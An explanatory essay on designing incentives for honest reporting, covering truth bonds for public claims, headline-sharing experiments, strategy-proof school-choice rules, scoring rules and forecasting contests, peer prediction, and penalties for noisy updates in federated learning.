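Suppose a café owner advertises that all her reviews come from real customers. She gains v if people believe her, and they ignore the claim unless she stakes a bond B on it. She loses the bond with probability a if the claim is false and with probability b if it is true, since arbiters make mistakes. An owner with fake reviews then gains v − aB on average by staking the bond, and an owner with real reviews gains v − bB. The honest owner does better to stake it, and the dishonest one does better not to, when

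v/a < B < v/b.

If v is £100, a is 0.5 and b is 0.05, the bond must be between £200 and £2,000. With a bond of £500, an honest owner gains £75 on average and a dishonest one loses £150.

Both limits are proportional to v, so a claim that reaches more people needs a larger bond. In *Truth warrants*, a doctoral dissertation at Boston University, Nichols (2025) suggests making the stake proportional to audience size, and Hanson suggests linking it to the number of readers. *Creating a Cost to Spread Misinformation on Social Media*, by Margolin and Wang, makes a related proposal to deal with people who post many messages in the hope that one will spread widely. Users would accept some liability for each post that they want to be eligible to spread. The liability would fall mainly on people who seek a large audience, and casual users could avoid it.

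Within the range, a smaller bond costs honest speakers less. The café owner expects to lose £10 if she stakes £200 and £100 if she stakes £2,000. But the audience learns more from a larger bond when speakers aren't certain of their facts. In the example, staking £500 is worthwhile only for someone who is at least two-thirds sure of her claim, and staking £1,000 only for someone who is at least 89 per cent sure. This supports Hanson's idea that readers could take a larger bond as a sign of greater confidence. A larger bond also gives a careless speaker a reason to check her claim first.

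The audience can't treat a missing bond as proof of dishonesty, because in practice some honest people will decline to stake anything. Van Alstyne argues that guaranteeing an honest advertisement costs nothing, so an advertiser who refuses is probably lying. This would be true if b were zero and tying up money were free. But the café owner in the example won't stake £200 on a claim worth only £5 to her, even if it is true, because she would expect to lose £10. If she also forgoes interest at 5 per cent a year, a one-year challenge period cuts the largest bond she would accept from £2,000 to £1,000. Van Alstyne's suggested period of 30 days would cut it only to about £1,850, but would give challengers less time to find a lie.

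The arbiter's mistakes narrow the range from both ends. Suppose challengers dispute five in eight false claims and one in four true ones, and the arbiter gets one case in five wrong. These rates give the values of a and b used above. The table shows how the limits change with the arbiter's error rate if challengers dispute claims at the same rates.

| Arbiter's error rate | Bond lost if claim is false (a) | Bond lost if claim is true (b) | Smallest bond | Largest bond |
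|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.563 | 0.025 | £178 | £4,000 |
| 20% | 0.500 | 0.050 | £200 | £2,000 |
| 30% | 0.438 | 0.075 | £229 | £1,333 |
| 40% | 0.375 | 0.100 | £267 | £1,000 |
| 50% | 0.313 | 0.125 | £320 | £800 |

In the last row, the arbiter's rulings are no more accurate than a coin toss, but the bond still separates honest speakers from liars because challengers dispute false claims more often than true ones. They would probably stop doing so once they learned that evidence made no difference to the ruling. They would then have no reason to prefer disputing false claims, so a and b would become equal and no bond would work.

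### What a challenge costs

Like a penalty for failed accusations, a challenge fee can deter honest people as well as bluffers. *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) quotes a passage in which Arbel and Gilbert suggest a single-digit percentage of the bounty. Whether such a fee is enough to deter bluffers depends on how often the arbiter is wrong. If the bond is £500 and the fee is 5 per cent of it, a challenge costs £25. If the arbiter gets one case in five wrong, someone who challenges a claim she knows to be true wins £100 on average, or £75 after the fee.

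If people therefore challenge every claim, a rises to 0.8 and b to 0.2, and the range shrinks to between £125 and £500. The fee must be above 20 per cent of the bond to discourage challenges to claims that are clearly true, unless gathering evidence is expensive. Above 80 per cent, even challenging an obvious lie is unprofitable. A fee below 10 per cent can therefore discourage challenges to true claims only if the arbiter's error rate is also below 10 per cent, or close to it.

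A fee that covers the cost of judging creates a different problem when the bond is small. If judging costs £100 and the bond is £50, nobody who wants to make money will challenge, even with perfect evidence. Hanson's double refund addresses this by giving a successful challenger the £50 bond plus £200, twice her £100 fee. She can then expect to profit if her chance of winning is above 40 per cent. Each bond would have a stated maximum payment for judging, which limits the publisher's costs.

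None of these rules would expose every lie because, as in the inspection game, challengers stop looking when almost all the claims they could check are true.

### Experiments with headlines

Nichols tested whether people share more truthful news when they can stake money on it. In the first of three experiments, 1,490 social media users each saw 10 true and 10 false headlines and decided which to share. To imitate a platform that rewards attention, Nichols paid them 5 cents for sharing a headline that earlier participants had found interesting and took away 5 cents for sharing a boring one, regardless of whether the headlines were true.

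One group could only share a headline or leave it. A second group could also endorse a headline as true at no cost. A third could share it with a warrant, which earned them 10 cents if the headline was true and lost them 10 cents if it was false. Endorsements and warrants were optional, so people in the second and third groups could still share headlines without them.

| Option offered | True headlines shared, compared with ordinary sharing | False headlines shared, compared with ordinary sharing | True headlines shared for each false one |
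|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sharing only | | | 0.78 |
| Free endorsement | +10.5 points | No clear change | 1.00 |
| Costly warrant | +24.3 points | −8.2 points | 1.64 |

The free endorsement probably failed to reduce false sharing because people could leave it off. Scimex's *How do we convince people to stop sharing misinformation on social media?* describes an Australian experiment in which one group could share only posts they declared to be true. That group shared less misinformation than people who saw no prompts, and less than people whom the researchers only asked about each post's accuracy. This declaration was also free, but people couldn't share without making it. According to Harper and Bambauer, such requirements also slightly reduce the sharing of true information.

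Much of the increase in true sharing may come from the extra 10 cents the experiment paid for each true headline with a warrant. A real bond only returns the speaker's own money, so outside the laboratory she would have to earn something similar from an audience that believed her.

The fall in false sharing is harder to explain with money. Interesting false headlines still paid 5 cents each when shared without a warrant, so someone who wanted to earn as much as possible would have shared them that way. But people in the warrant group did this with only about 1.4 of the five such headlines they saw, compared with 1.95 in the free endorsement group. Nichols suggests that the option to stake money makes people think more about accuracy in general. The warrant group also spent slightly longer on each headline, but this accounted for only about 1 percentage point of the 23-point difference between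 the two groups in how much more true than false news they shared.

The second experiment asked 2,003 people to rate the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 7. A label saying that somebody had staked money on the truth of a headline raised the average rating of true headlines from 5.05 to 5.41. It also raised the average rating of false ones by 0.29 points, to 2.41. A free endorsement raised the rating of false headlines by the same amount, but raised that of true ones by less. A liar who is willing to lose the bond can therefore gain some credibility until a challenger exposes him.

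Nichols didn't find this effect on false headlines in the third experiment, where 1,784 people had shared headlines themselves before rating others. Warrants still raised the rating of true headlines, by 0.29 points. The results may differ because people who have used a warrant read the label more carefully, but the two experiments also used partly different headlines, and one comparison isn't enough to identify the cause.

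The third experiment also added a group who received no money for sharing. Compared with this group, paying people to share interesting headlines raised the sharing of false ones by 27.4 percentage points. When people could also use warrants, false sharing was still 15.7 points higher than in the unpaid group, so warrants undid a little over two-fifths of the increase.

In all three experiments the researchers knew in advance which headlines were true, and the computer added or deducted the money automatically. In effect, every false warrant lost its stake and no true one did, so a was 1 and b was 0. Nobody had to pay for a challenge, find evidence or persuade an arbiter.

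### Warrants and seller ratings

A bond may be more useful to an unknown seller than to one with hundreds of good ratings. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a draft paper, compared bonds and ratings in an online trading game. The 250 participants, all buyers, played up to seven rounds and could buy up to three products per round from seven computer-controlled sellers.

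Every seller advertised high quality, but some supplied low quality. A good product was worth 14 to the buyer and cost 6 to make, while a bad one was worth 6 and cost 2. Half of the participants saw only the price, the brand and its ratings. The others could also see whether the seller had staked a warrant. They could challenge a false warrant for a small fee and collect the stake. Products sold for 10 without a warrant and 12 with one. Sellers could change their brand name after any round to escape bad ratings, as dishonest sellers do on real platforms, but they could not recover a lost stake that way.

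The paper derives a minimum for the warrant, w, from the seller's gain and the probability p that a buyer successfully challenges a lie:

w > (price of a good product − cost of a bad one) / p.

This is the lower limit v/a from the café example. The paper doesn't need an upper limit, because its arbiter never makes mistakes.

With a price of 12, a cost of 2 and certain detection, the warrant w has to be above 10 for lying to lose money. In the experiment, w was 8, so a seller who staked a warrant on a bad product and lost it still made a profit of 2. But an honest seller with a warrant made 6, so lying was the worse choice. When the alternative to lying is an honest sale, the warrant only has to exceed what a seller saves by making a bad product, divided by p, the probability that buyers catch the lie. In the game, this threshold is 4 if buyers catch every lie and 8 if they catch half.

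A warrant raised a product's sales by 0.31 units a round, and a better rating raised them by 0.16. The paper describes the warrant's effect as nearly twice as large, but the 0.16 appears to be for one extra point of net rating. If so, a two-point lead would raise sales about as much as a warrant. Part of the warrant's advantage came from taking sales from other products in the same market. Compared with similar products in the ratings-only market, products without warrants sold 0.19 fewer units a round and those with warrants sold about 0.12 more. Products with warrants also made their first sale about 1.8 rounds earlier than products in the ratings-only market.

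Buyers chose products with warrants more often even though these products cost 20 per cent more, which suggests that buyers value a guarantee. The results don't show that warrants make sellers honest, because the sellers followed fixed programmes, such as always cheating, or selling good products for two rounds and then switching to bad ones. The paper reports fewer false claims in the market with warrants, but according to a note left in the draft, this result still needs statistical testing.

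Buyers also ended up worse off on average with warrants than without. Their budgets were the same in both markets, so they could afford less at the higher prices, and total sales were 11.4 per cent lower. Some buyers lost money by challenging true claims. The paper suggests explaining the cost of such challenges more clearly in future, but buyers made this mistake even though the arbiter never wrongly upheld a challenge. If arbiters sometimes did, baseless challenges would be more tempting.

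### Half-truths and claims nobody can settle

An arbiter can rule on whether a café's reviews are real, but many claims that matter in politics are less clear. In *Truth Markets and Their Discontents* (2026), Harper and Bambauer give the example of cancer deaths, which are rising in total but falling when adjusted for an ageing population. A statement such as "democracy is doomed" is even harder to judge. News stories also change from hour to hour, so the parties would have to agree on which version the bond covers.

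Supporters of bonds mostly accept this limit. Hanson confines his proposal to claims that an attentive, neutral judge could find false. For questions whose answers will become clear only later, he suggests prediction markets, in which people bet on the answer. Nichols sees an advantage in making warrants optional, because speakers can stake money on their factual statements and leave their opinions without a bond. But speakers may then phrase their most misleading claims as opinions.

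A speaker can also mislead people without saying anything false. Van Alstyne describes an advertisement about Joe Biden's efforts to have a Ukrainian prosecutor removed while Biden's son sat on the board of a Ukrainian company. Each statement in it was roughly accurate, but together they implied that Biden was protecting the company, when he actually wanted corruption prosecuted. Van Alstyne proposes returning half of the pledge for a half-truth, using the graded scales that fact-checkers already have.

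This makes half-truths cheaper than lies. With a bond of £200, the café owner's false claim gains her nothing on average. A half-truth that customers find equally convincing would gain her £50, because she risks only half of the bond. To deter the half-truth, the bond would have to be £400. Lagziel and Lehrer warn that contestants will choose whichever manipulation the rules punish lightly, and this seems to apply here. An arbiter who judges the overall impression, as Hanson suggests for news articles, could treat an effective half-truth as a lie. But arbiters would probably disagree more often about impressions than about facts.

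### Speakers who can afford to lose

Rich speakers can stake larger bonds than poor ones. This would not matter much if everybody could borrow the money and gained equally from being believed. Van Alstyne suggests that a candidate with little money could have a fact-checker approve her message in advance, and investors could then put up the bond at little risk. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, Gilbert suggests that a newspaper could pay premiums to an insurer to cover the bond.

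But insurance also protects liars. If it covers 80 per cent of the loss, a dishonest café owner risks only a fifth of the bond, so the smallest bond that deters her rises from £200 to £1,000, ignoring the premium. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that an insured journalist could have a friend short-sell the insurer's shares and then publish a falsehood. Insurers would therefore need to check claims themselves, or charge much more to speakers who had lost bonds before.

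The same reader raised a harder problem. Just before a presidential election, a false story in a trusted outlet might be worth $50 million to a candidate, even if a ruling came after the vote. With a = 0.5, only a bond of more than $100 million would deter the lie. A reliable newspaper that gains $1 million from an important story, and has a 5 per cent chance of losing its bond by mistake, would stake at most $20 million. Any bond large enough to deter the candidate would therefore also deter the newspaper.

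Van Alstyne proposes raising the minimum pledge as long as advertisers keep paying it and lying. This can work when liars and honest advertisers gain similar amounts from being believed. In the election example, a higher minimum would drive out the newspaper long before the candidate. Readers could also demand larger bonds for stories that would be especially valuable to a liar, as the reader of Hanson's post noted, but they would have to guess who stood to gain and how much.

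### Arbiters and their audience

Even an accurate arbiter is of little use if the audience thinks the rulings are biased. Harper and Bambauer expect many people to see truth bounties as another attempt by elites to define fake news. Retired judges would be credible but expensive, and many people distrust experts. Any arbiters would also come under pressure once large sums depended on their decisions.

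Van Alstyne would divide the work so that nobody has too much control. A body drawn from rival news organisations would define what counts as a false advertisement, independent fact-checkers or jurors would apply the definition, and the platform would only hold and pay out the money. He suggests that jurors could be drawn at random from Fox and CNN viewers. Nichols cites research in which randomly chosen groups of ordinary people judged news about as accurately as experts. Some platforms already use such juries for smaller disputes. The examples in the marketplace paper are Meituan, a Chinese food delivery service, and Idle Fish, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

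Juries may find election claims harder to judge than everyday disputes, such as an argument about a cold meal. In Nichols's experiments, the option of a warrant led strong Democrats and strong Republicans to share relatively more true news, as it did moderates. But a label showing that someone else had staked money on a headline had no detectable effect on these partisans' ratings. It raised moderates' ratings of true headlines by 0.49 points in the second experiment and 0.35 in the third. Bonds may therefore influence what partisans say more than what they believe, even before there is a ruling for them to dispute.

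### Why few speakers take part

Bonds of this kind need no new law, yet hardly any publishers offer them. Hanson considers three explanations, the first being that a bond would remind readers how often newspapers make mistakes. He quotes a 2007 study of American papers in which just over 59 per cent of articles contained an error. If any error counted and challengers proved half of them, an honest publisher would lose the bond on about 30 per cent of articles. In the café example, b would be 0.295 instead of 0.05, and the largest acceptable bond would fall from £2,000 to £339. Hanson would therefore have bonds pay out mainly on articles that are wrong or misleading about their central claims.

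His second explanation is that nobody has tried hard enough for long enough, though several people have now tried. Marginal Revolution's *Truth Bounties* (2012) described TruthMarket, where people pooled money to challenge others to prove or refute a public claim. If nobody won the bounty in time, the contributors got back 80 per cent of their money and whoever started the challenge kept the rest. Unlike a bond, this didn't require the speaker to stake anything, so people could challenge a politician's claim even if the politician didn't want to take part. But TruthMarket still needed a record of large bounties and credible rulings before people would take it seriously.

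*Decentralized Curation* sets out a design for news in which authors publish with a bond, anyone may challenge them, and an outside, decentralised system settles disputes about accuracy. Curators separately judge whether the news is relevant. Arbel and Gilbert set up a non-profit called Pledged to put their own proposal into practice. Gilbert described the difficulty as "a chicken-and-egg problem". Speakers gain little from a label that the audience doesn't recognise, and the audience won't learn to recognise it until many speakers use it.

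The third explanation is that readers don't care much about accuracy. Hanson suspects people follow the news partly to have something to talk about, and Harper and Bambauer think many prefer stories that flatter their own side. In the model this means v is small, so an honest newspaper would gain almost nothing by staking a bond. With shrinking revenues, it also has little money to put at risk. Gilbert accepts that bounties can't help people who only want to hear their own opinions, but he hopes to reach those who want the truth and can't tell which sources to trust.

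The reader who criticised Hanson's proposal thought journalism was the wrong place to start. Good newspapers would almost never lose a bond, so the public would rarely see the arbiters at work and would have little reason to trust them. Arbiters could first build a reputation by settling more routine disputes, where losing a bond is less embarrassing. Online marketplaces may be a better starting point, because a buyer who believes a false advertisement loses her own money, so she has a direct reason to look for the guarantee.

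## Rules under which the truthful report is the best report

An arbiter can check whether a café's reviews are real, but not which school a family likes best or how likely a forecaster thinks it is to rain. When people compete by reporting such preferences or beliefs, audits and bonds are of little use, because nobody can prove that a report is false. The organiser can instead choose rules under which lying doesn't help. A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can do better by lying, whatever the others do, so an honest participant doesn't have to guess who else is lying.

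### School choice

Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy apply to three schools with one seat each. Each pupil prefers school A to B, and B to C. Each school ranks the pupils, for example by how close they live. Cy has priority at A, and Ann has priority at B.

Under the Boston rule, each school first gives its seats to pupils who ranked it first, in order of priority. Schools with seats left then consider the pupils who ranked them second, and so on. If everyone is honest, all three apply to A and Cy gets the seat. Ann and Bo then apply to B, where Ann has priority, so Bo goes to C.

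Bo can do better by falsely ranking B first. He is then B's only applicant in the first round, and he gets the seat permanently. Ann loses to Cy at A, and B is full by the time she applies there. She could have protected her place at B by ranking it first, but she would have given up any chance of A.

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, makes no place final until the end. Pupils apply to their first choices, and each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to their next choices, and a school drops a pupil it was holding if someone with higher priority applies. If Bo ranks B first, B holds him only until A rejects Ann. She then applies to B and takes the seat because she has higher priority there, so ranking A first did not hurt her chance of getting into B.

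| School each pupil gets | Ann | Bo | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston rule, everyone honest | B | C | A |
| Boston rule, Bo falsely ranks B first | C | B | A |
| Deferred acceptance, Bo honest or not | B | C | A |

Boston used its rule to assign more than 75,000 pupils between 1999 and 2005. A group of about 180 well-informed parents met regularly to discuss how to fill in the form, and advised members to pair a popular first choice with a less popular "safe" second one. Other families didn't know this. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues found that nearly 20 per cent of pupils listed two oversubscribed schools as their top choices, and 27 per cent of them got none of the schools they had listed. Many unassigned pupils could have got one of their listed schools by ranking them differently. This was an important argument in the city's decision to adopt deferred acceptance in 2005.

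Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, worked out who gains from the Boston rule when some pupils are sincere (they always report truthfully) and others are sophisticated (they choose their best strategy). They proved that in equilibrium, sincere pupils in effect lose their priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their first choice. If there are several equilibria, one of them is at least as good for every pupil as any other. In that equilibrium, each sophisticated pupil does at least as well as she would under deferred acceptance.

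This may explain why the leader of the parents' group opposed the change and asked the city to help parents make informed choices instead. But the group had little reason to share its advice. Pathak and Sönmez also showed that when a sincere pupil becomes sophisticated, she does at least as well as before, but the other sophisticated pupils do no better and may do worse.

Some sincere pupils gain from the Boston rule too. If Bo really liked B best, his honest first choice would beat Ann's priority there, but under deferred acceptance he would lose the seat to her. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) found that in large school systems that put many pupils in the same priority class, many sincere pupils may prefer the Boston rule and many sophisticated ones may prefer deferred acceptance. It is therefore easier to defend a strategy-proof rule as a way to protect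 people like Ann than as a way to make every honest family better off. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) lists college admissions in China and schools in Charlotte, Beijing and Barcelona as examples of the Boston rule or its variants.

### Limits of strategy-proof rules

Organisers can't always find a strategy-proof rule. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this for voting rules that always pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, where one particular voter's favourite always wins. Under every other rule, somebody will sometimes gain by lying. For example, a voter may abandon a hopeless favourite to support whichever of the two leading candidates they prefer.

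The theorem doesn't apply to deferred acceptance because Ann cares only about her own school, not where Bo and Cy go. Organisers can also avoid the theorem's limits by using money. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values the item at £100 gains nothing by bidding £90, since this doesn't change what she pays if she wins, and she may lose to a bid of £95. If she bids £110, the extra £10 matters only when the highest rival bid is between £100 and £110, and then she pays more than the item is worth to her.

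A strategy-proof rule also makes honesty the best choice only for the report it asks for. Deferred acceptance gives Bo no reason to lie about which school he prefers, but his parents may still give a false address to get him priority at B. The schools need audits to prevent that.

Some people misreport even when they can't gain by it. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, which used deferred acceptance. Applicants ranked the same programme with and without funding as separate options, and many ranked the unfunded option higher, although the funding came with no conditions. In a laboratory experiment by Chen and Sönmez, about a fifth of participants were honest under the Boston rule, where honesty was a poor strategy, and a sizeable minority misreported under deferred acceptance. People may not understand the rule, or may not believe an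 organiser who says honesty is safe. Those who misreport by mistake can end up worse off even under a strategy-proof rule, which only protects honest people from the strategies of others.

### Paying forecasters for accuracy

A forecaster's belief is also hard to check. If she says an event has a 55 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, she may still have been honest, and her estimate may even have been correct. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives her the highest expected score for reporting the probability she believes. A common one is the quadratic score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to assess weather forecasts. If she reports a probability y, her score is

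1 − (1 − y)² if the event happens, and 1 − y² if it doesn't.

If she believes the probability is p, she therefore expects a score of

1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when y = p. If she believes the probability is 0.55, her expected score is 0.7525 when she reports 0.55 and 0.7489 when she reports 0.61.

Some reasonable-looking formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose the organiser subtracts the distance between the report and the outcome from 1, without squaring it. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.55 then expects a score of 0.505 if she reports 0.55, and 0.55 if she claims to be certain the event will happen.

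### One prize for the best forecast

Organisers seldom pay each forecaster an amount set by their own score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to pay than many small ones. But when only the top scorer wins, forecasters care about beating their rivals, and the scoring rule no longer ensures that truthful reporting is their best strategy.

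Suppose the forecaster who believes the probability is 0.55 has one rival, who reports 0.60. If she honestly reports 0.55, she outscores the rival only when the event doesn't happen, so she wins 45 per cent of the time. If she reports 0.61, she wins whenever the event happens, which is 55 per cent of the time. Lying lowers her expected score by 0.0036 but raises her chance of winning by ten percentage points.

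Her rival can respond by reporting 62 per cent. If both believe the event is more likely than not and stick to their beliefs, the only equilibrium is for both to report 100 per cent. The organiser then can't tell whether they believed the probability was 55 per cent or 95 per cent.

A single prize can also go to a less accurate forecaster. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is exactly right, but she can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't.

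Contestants have exploited this. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions, runs an annual contest to forecast US college basketball games. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Witkowski and colleagues note that this strategy makes the forecasts less accurate and diverts effort into predicting other contestants.

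A forecaster can still improve her chance of winning by misreporting when the contest covers a large number of events, although many organisers hope that this will solve the problem because luck matters less. Suppose the two forecasters face 100 independent events, each with a true probability of 0.55, and the rival reports 0.60 every time. Our forecaster now wins 69 per cent of the time by reporting honestly and only 13 per cent of the time by reporting 0.61. But she wins about 82 per cent of the time by reporting 0.599, because she then gets the higher total score if at most 59 of the events happen, whereas with honest reports she does so only if at most 57 happen.

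Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, call this hedging and compare it to a sports team slowing the game down to protect a lead. They analysed a contest in which one forecaster knows the true probabilities and her rivals know nothing and report about 0.5. If each event has a 10 or 90 per cent chance and there are at least 32 events, she does better by moving every report 20 percentage points towards her rivals' reports than by staying close to the truth. Adding more events doesn't remove this incentive. But they also found that two forecasters will be approximately honest if both think they can win and are uncertain enough about each other's reports. Some real contests may meet these conditions, but an organiser can't easily check.

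### A lottery for better forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest can make honesty strictly the best choice for every forecaster only if it picks the winner partly by chance. If a contest on one yes-or-no event doesn't use chance and the rivals' reports are fixed, a given report always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. A forecaster could hold any of infinitely many beliefs, so these four possibilities are too few to give each belief its own best report.

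They therefore proposed a lottery. Each of n forecasters wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others).

The organiser uses a proper scoring rule with scores between 0 and 1, such as the quadratic score. Every forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, and scoring better than the others raises it. A forecaster's report changes only her own score, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. The forecasters' chances always add up to 1. Dividing each score by the total would also achieve this, but the total depends on whether the event happens, and this would distort the reports.

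In the example with one rival at 0.60, an honest report of 0.55 now wins 50.1 per cent of the time and a report of 0.61 wins 49.9 per cent. Honesty is again the better strategy, but only slightly. If the prize is $10,000, lying costs an average of $18, so even a mild dislike of lying could matter more than the lottery.

The incentive grows if the organiser runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The table shows how often the better-informed forecaster wins in the same example, with ties broken at random.

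| Number of events | Lotteries, honest reports of 0.55 | Lotteries, false reports of 0.61 | Highest total score, honest reports of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 45% |
| 100 | 51.0% | 49.6% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 53.2% | 48.6% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 59.9% | 45.6% | almost 100% |

With 10,000 events, a forecaster who lies loses 14 percentage points. Witkowski and colleagues proved that the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent as the number of independent events grows, but it does so slowly. The table shows how much accuracy the organiser gives up compared with a contest in which people are honest and the highest score wins.

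Contests with more forecasters need many more events. Suppose one forecaster out of 100 is always right and the other 99 are always completely wrong. The accurate forecaster has only a 2 per cent chance of winning each lottery, compared with about 1 per cent for each of the others. Over 100 events she expects to win two lotteries, and about eight of the others will probably win three or more.

Frongillo and colleagues proved that the number of events this method needs grows roughly in proportion to n log n. They also found a faster method, which adds up each forecaster's scores and picks the winner with probability proportional to

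e^(η × total score)

where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. A single report then has only a small and nearly proportional effect on the forecaster's chance of winning, so she has little to gain by exaggerating. She may still shade her reports, but any report more than 4η from her belief is worse than some alternative, whatever the others do.

Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events. Suppose the organiser of a contest with that many forecasters wants to be 95 per cent sure that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's on the quadratic scale. According to Frongillo and colleagues' formulas, about 1,800 events are enough if everyone is honest and the highest score wins. Their faster method needs at most about 196,000, with reports within one percentage point of beliefs, and the lotteries need at most about 2.3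 million. These are worst-case guarantees, and fewer events may often be enough, but they suggest that a contest of this size needs many more events if it has to give forecasters a reason to be honest.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *WOMAC* that they know of no significant competition that has used either method. They think one important reason is that both pick the winner partly by chance. Their proposal avoids lotteries by scoring each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, with more weight on those who turned out to be accurate. If a forecaster reports 0.06 for an event with a true probability of 0.05 and the event happens, she gets a heavy penalty under the usual rule. Under theirs, she might be scored against an estimate of 0.04, which is close to her report.

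On real forecasting data, this method was better than the standard one at predicting who would do well on new questions. Its effect on honesty is less certain. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that, under fairly broad conditions, honesty is an equilibrium if the organiser scores forecasters against the true probabilities. This doesn't contradict the proof that contests need chance, because an equilibrium only requires honesty to be the best response when rivals are honest. But real organisers don't know the true probabilities, and Srinivasan and colleagues haven't proved the same result for the combined estimate.

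### Reports that nobody can check

Some reports can't be scored against an outcome. For example, only the customer knows whether she enjoyed her meal at a café. In such cases, peer prediction can pay people according to how their reports compare with those of others.

The simplest version pays two customers if their reports agree, but this can reward lying. Suppose 80 per cent of cafés are good and serve a good meal 90 per cent of the time, while the rest do so 40 per cent of the time. A customer who has a bad meal should conclude that the café is probably poor. But the next customer still has a 60 per cent chance of a good meal, so if he reports honestly, she is more likely to match his report by saying that hers was good.

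Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this problem in 2005 by treating each rating as a forecast. If a customer reports a bad meal, the organiser records a 60 per cent chance that the next customer will report a good one. If she reports a good meal, the forecast is 85 per cent. The organiser pays her the quadratic score of that forecast. If the next customer is honest, a customer who had a bad meal expects 0.76 for reporting it and 0.698 for lying. After a good meal, she also expects more for honesty, 0.873 compared with 0.81.

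Unlike a strategy-proof rule, this one makes honesty her best choice only if she expects others to be honest. If everyone else always reports a good meal, she gets 0.978 by doing the same and 0.84 by reporting a bad one. Always reporting a good meal is therefore also an equilibrium, and it pays more than the average of 0.85 that customers get when everyone is honest, even though the reports contain no information. Always reporting a bad meal is another equilibrium, but it pays only 0.64.

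Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013 for people who rate several things. In a simple version, two customers each get 1 if they agree about the same café and lose 1 if their ratings of two different cafés match. If both always say "good", the gain and loss cancel. If both are honest, they agree about the same café 76 per cent of the time and about different ones 68 per cent of the time, so each gets 0.08 on average. But customers could do better by reporting something easier to agree on, such as whether the café has smart furniture. If half of all cafés do, each customer gets 0.5 on average.

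*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) reviews some of the evidence on peer prediction. Waggoner and Chen proved that comparing people's reports elicits their common knowledge, which isn't always the truth. Gao and colleagues found in 2014 that human raters could settle on dishonest strategies even when an honest equilibrium existed. However, Karger and colleagues found in 2021 that peer prediction produced forecasts about as accurate as those from scoring against real outcomes.

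The payments must also outweigh whatever else a reviewer gains by lying. In the example, a customer with a bad meal loses 0.0625 of the payment scale by praising it. If the café owner offers her £5 for a good review, the organiser must multiply the scores by at least £80 to keep her honest. He can recover most of the cost by charging every reviewer a fixed fee, because the incentive to be honest depends only on the difference between the two scores.

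### Rival firms that train a shared model

Dorner and colleagues applied a similar idea to competing firms that train a machine learning model together. In federated learning, each firm uses its own data to calculate an update to a shared model, and a central server combines the updates. The firms get a better model without sharing their data. But a firm that wants its rivals' models to be worse than its own can send a corrupted update.

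In the simplest version of the model, ten firms want to estimate an average, such as how much a typical customer spends. Each sends a server the average from its own data, and the server returns the average of all ten messages. A firm can add random noise to its message and then subtract a tenth of that noise from the result, so its estimate is as good as if it had been honest. Its rivals can't do this because they don't know what it added. If the noise has a variance of 100, each rival's expected squared error rises by 1.

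Each firm's reward rises with the average error of its rivals and falls with its own error. A firm therefore always gains by adding more noise, as long as the others give the server's estimate any weight. Dorner and colleagues proved that no equilibrium exists in which every firm's distortion is finite, so the firms can't learn from each other.

Their remedy is a penalty of C times the squared distance between a firm's message and the average message, which the server shares equally among the other firms. Noise with a variance of 100 raises the firm's own squared distance by 81 on average and that of each rival by 1. After the firm receives its share of the rivals' penalties, its net payment has risen by 80C. The noise was worth 1 to it, so it does better to be honest if C is greater than 1/80. With N firms, the condition is

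C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1).

The penalty can be smaller when there are more firms, because each firm's noise does less damage to the others and stands out more from the average. With three firms, C must exceed 1/3. With two firms, no penalty works, because both messages are equally far from their average and the payments cancel. Honest firms neither gain nor lose on average, so the payments need not discourage them from joining. Dishonest equilibria also exist, but Dorner and colleagues expect firms to have trouble coordinating on them.

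If the firms can't exchange money, the server can punish a suspicious message by returning a noisier estimate to the sender. Dorner and colleagues at first missed that a firm that relies entirely on its own data doesn't care what the server returns, so it can corrupt the average as much as it likes. They found the mistake while using a language model to try to translate their results into a form a computer could check. The corrected theorem assumes that every firm gives the shared estimate at least some weight.

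The researchers also simulated training models to recognise handwriting and to classify the sentiment of tweets. A third of the participants added noise to their updates, but when the penalty was large enough, they did best by adding almost none. Honest participants paid little. In the handwriting test, 90 per cent of them paid less than 0.006 on average, even with a penalty several times larger than needed to discourage heavy noise. Such heavy noise increased the model's loss, a measure of its error, by 0.042. Using the median update instead of the average, a common defence against corrupted data, reduced the damage, but participants could cause as much harm as before by adding more noise.

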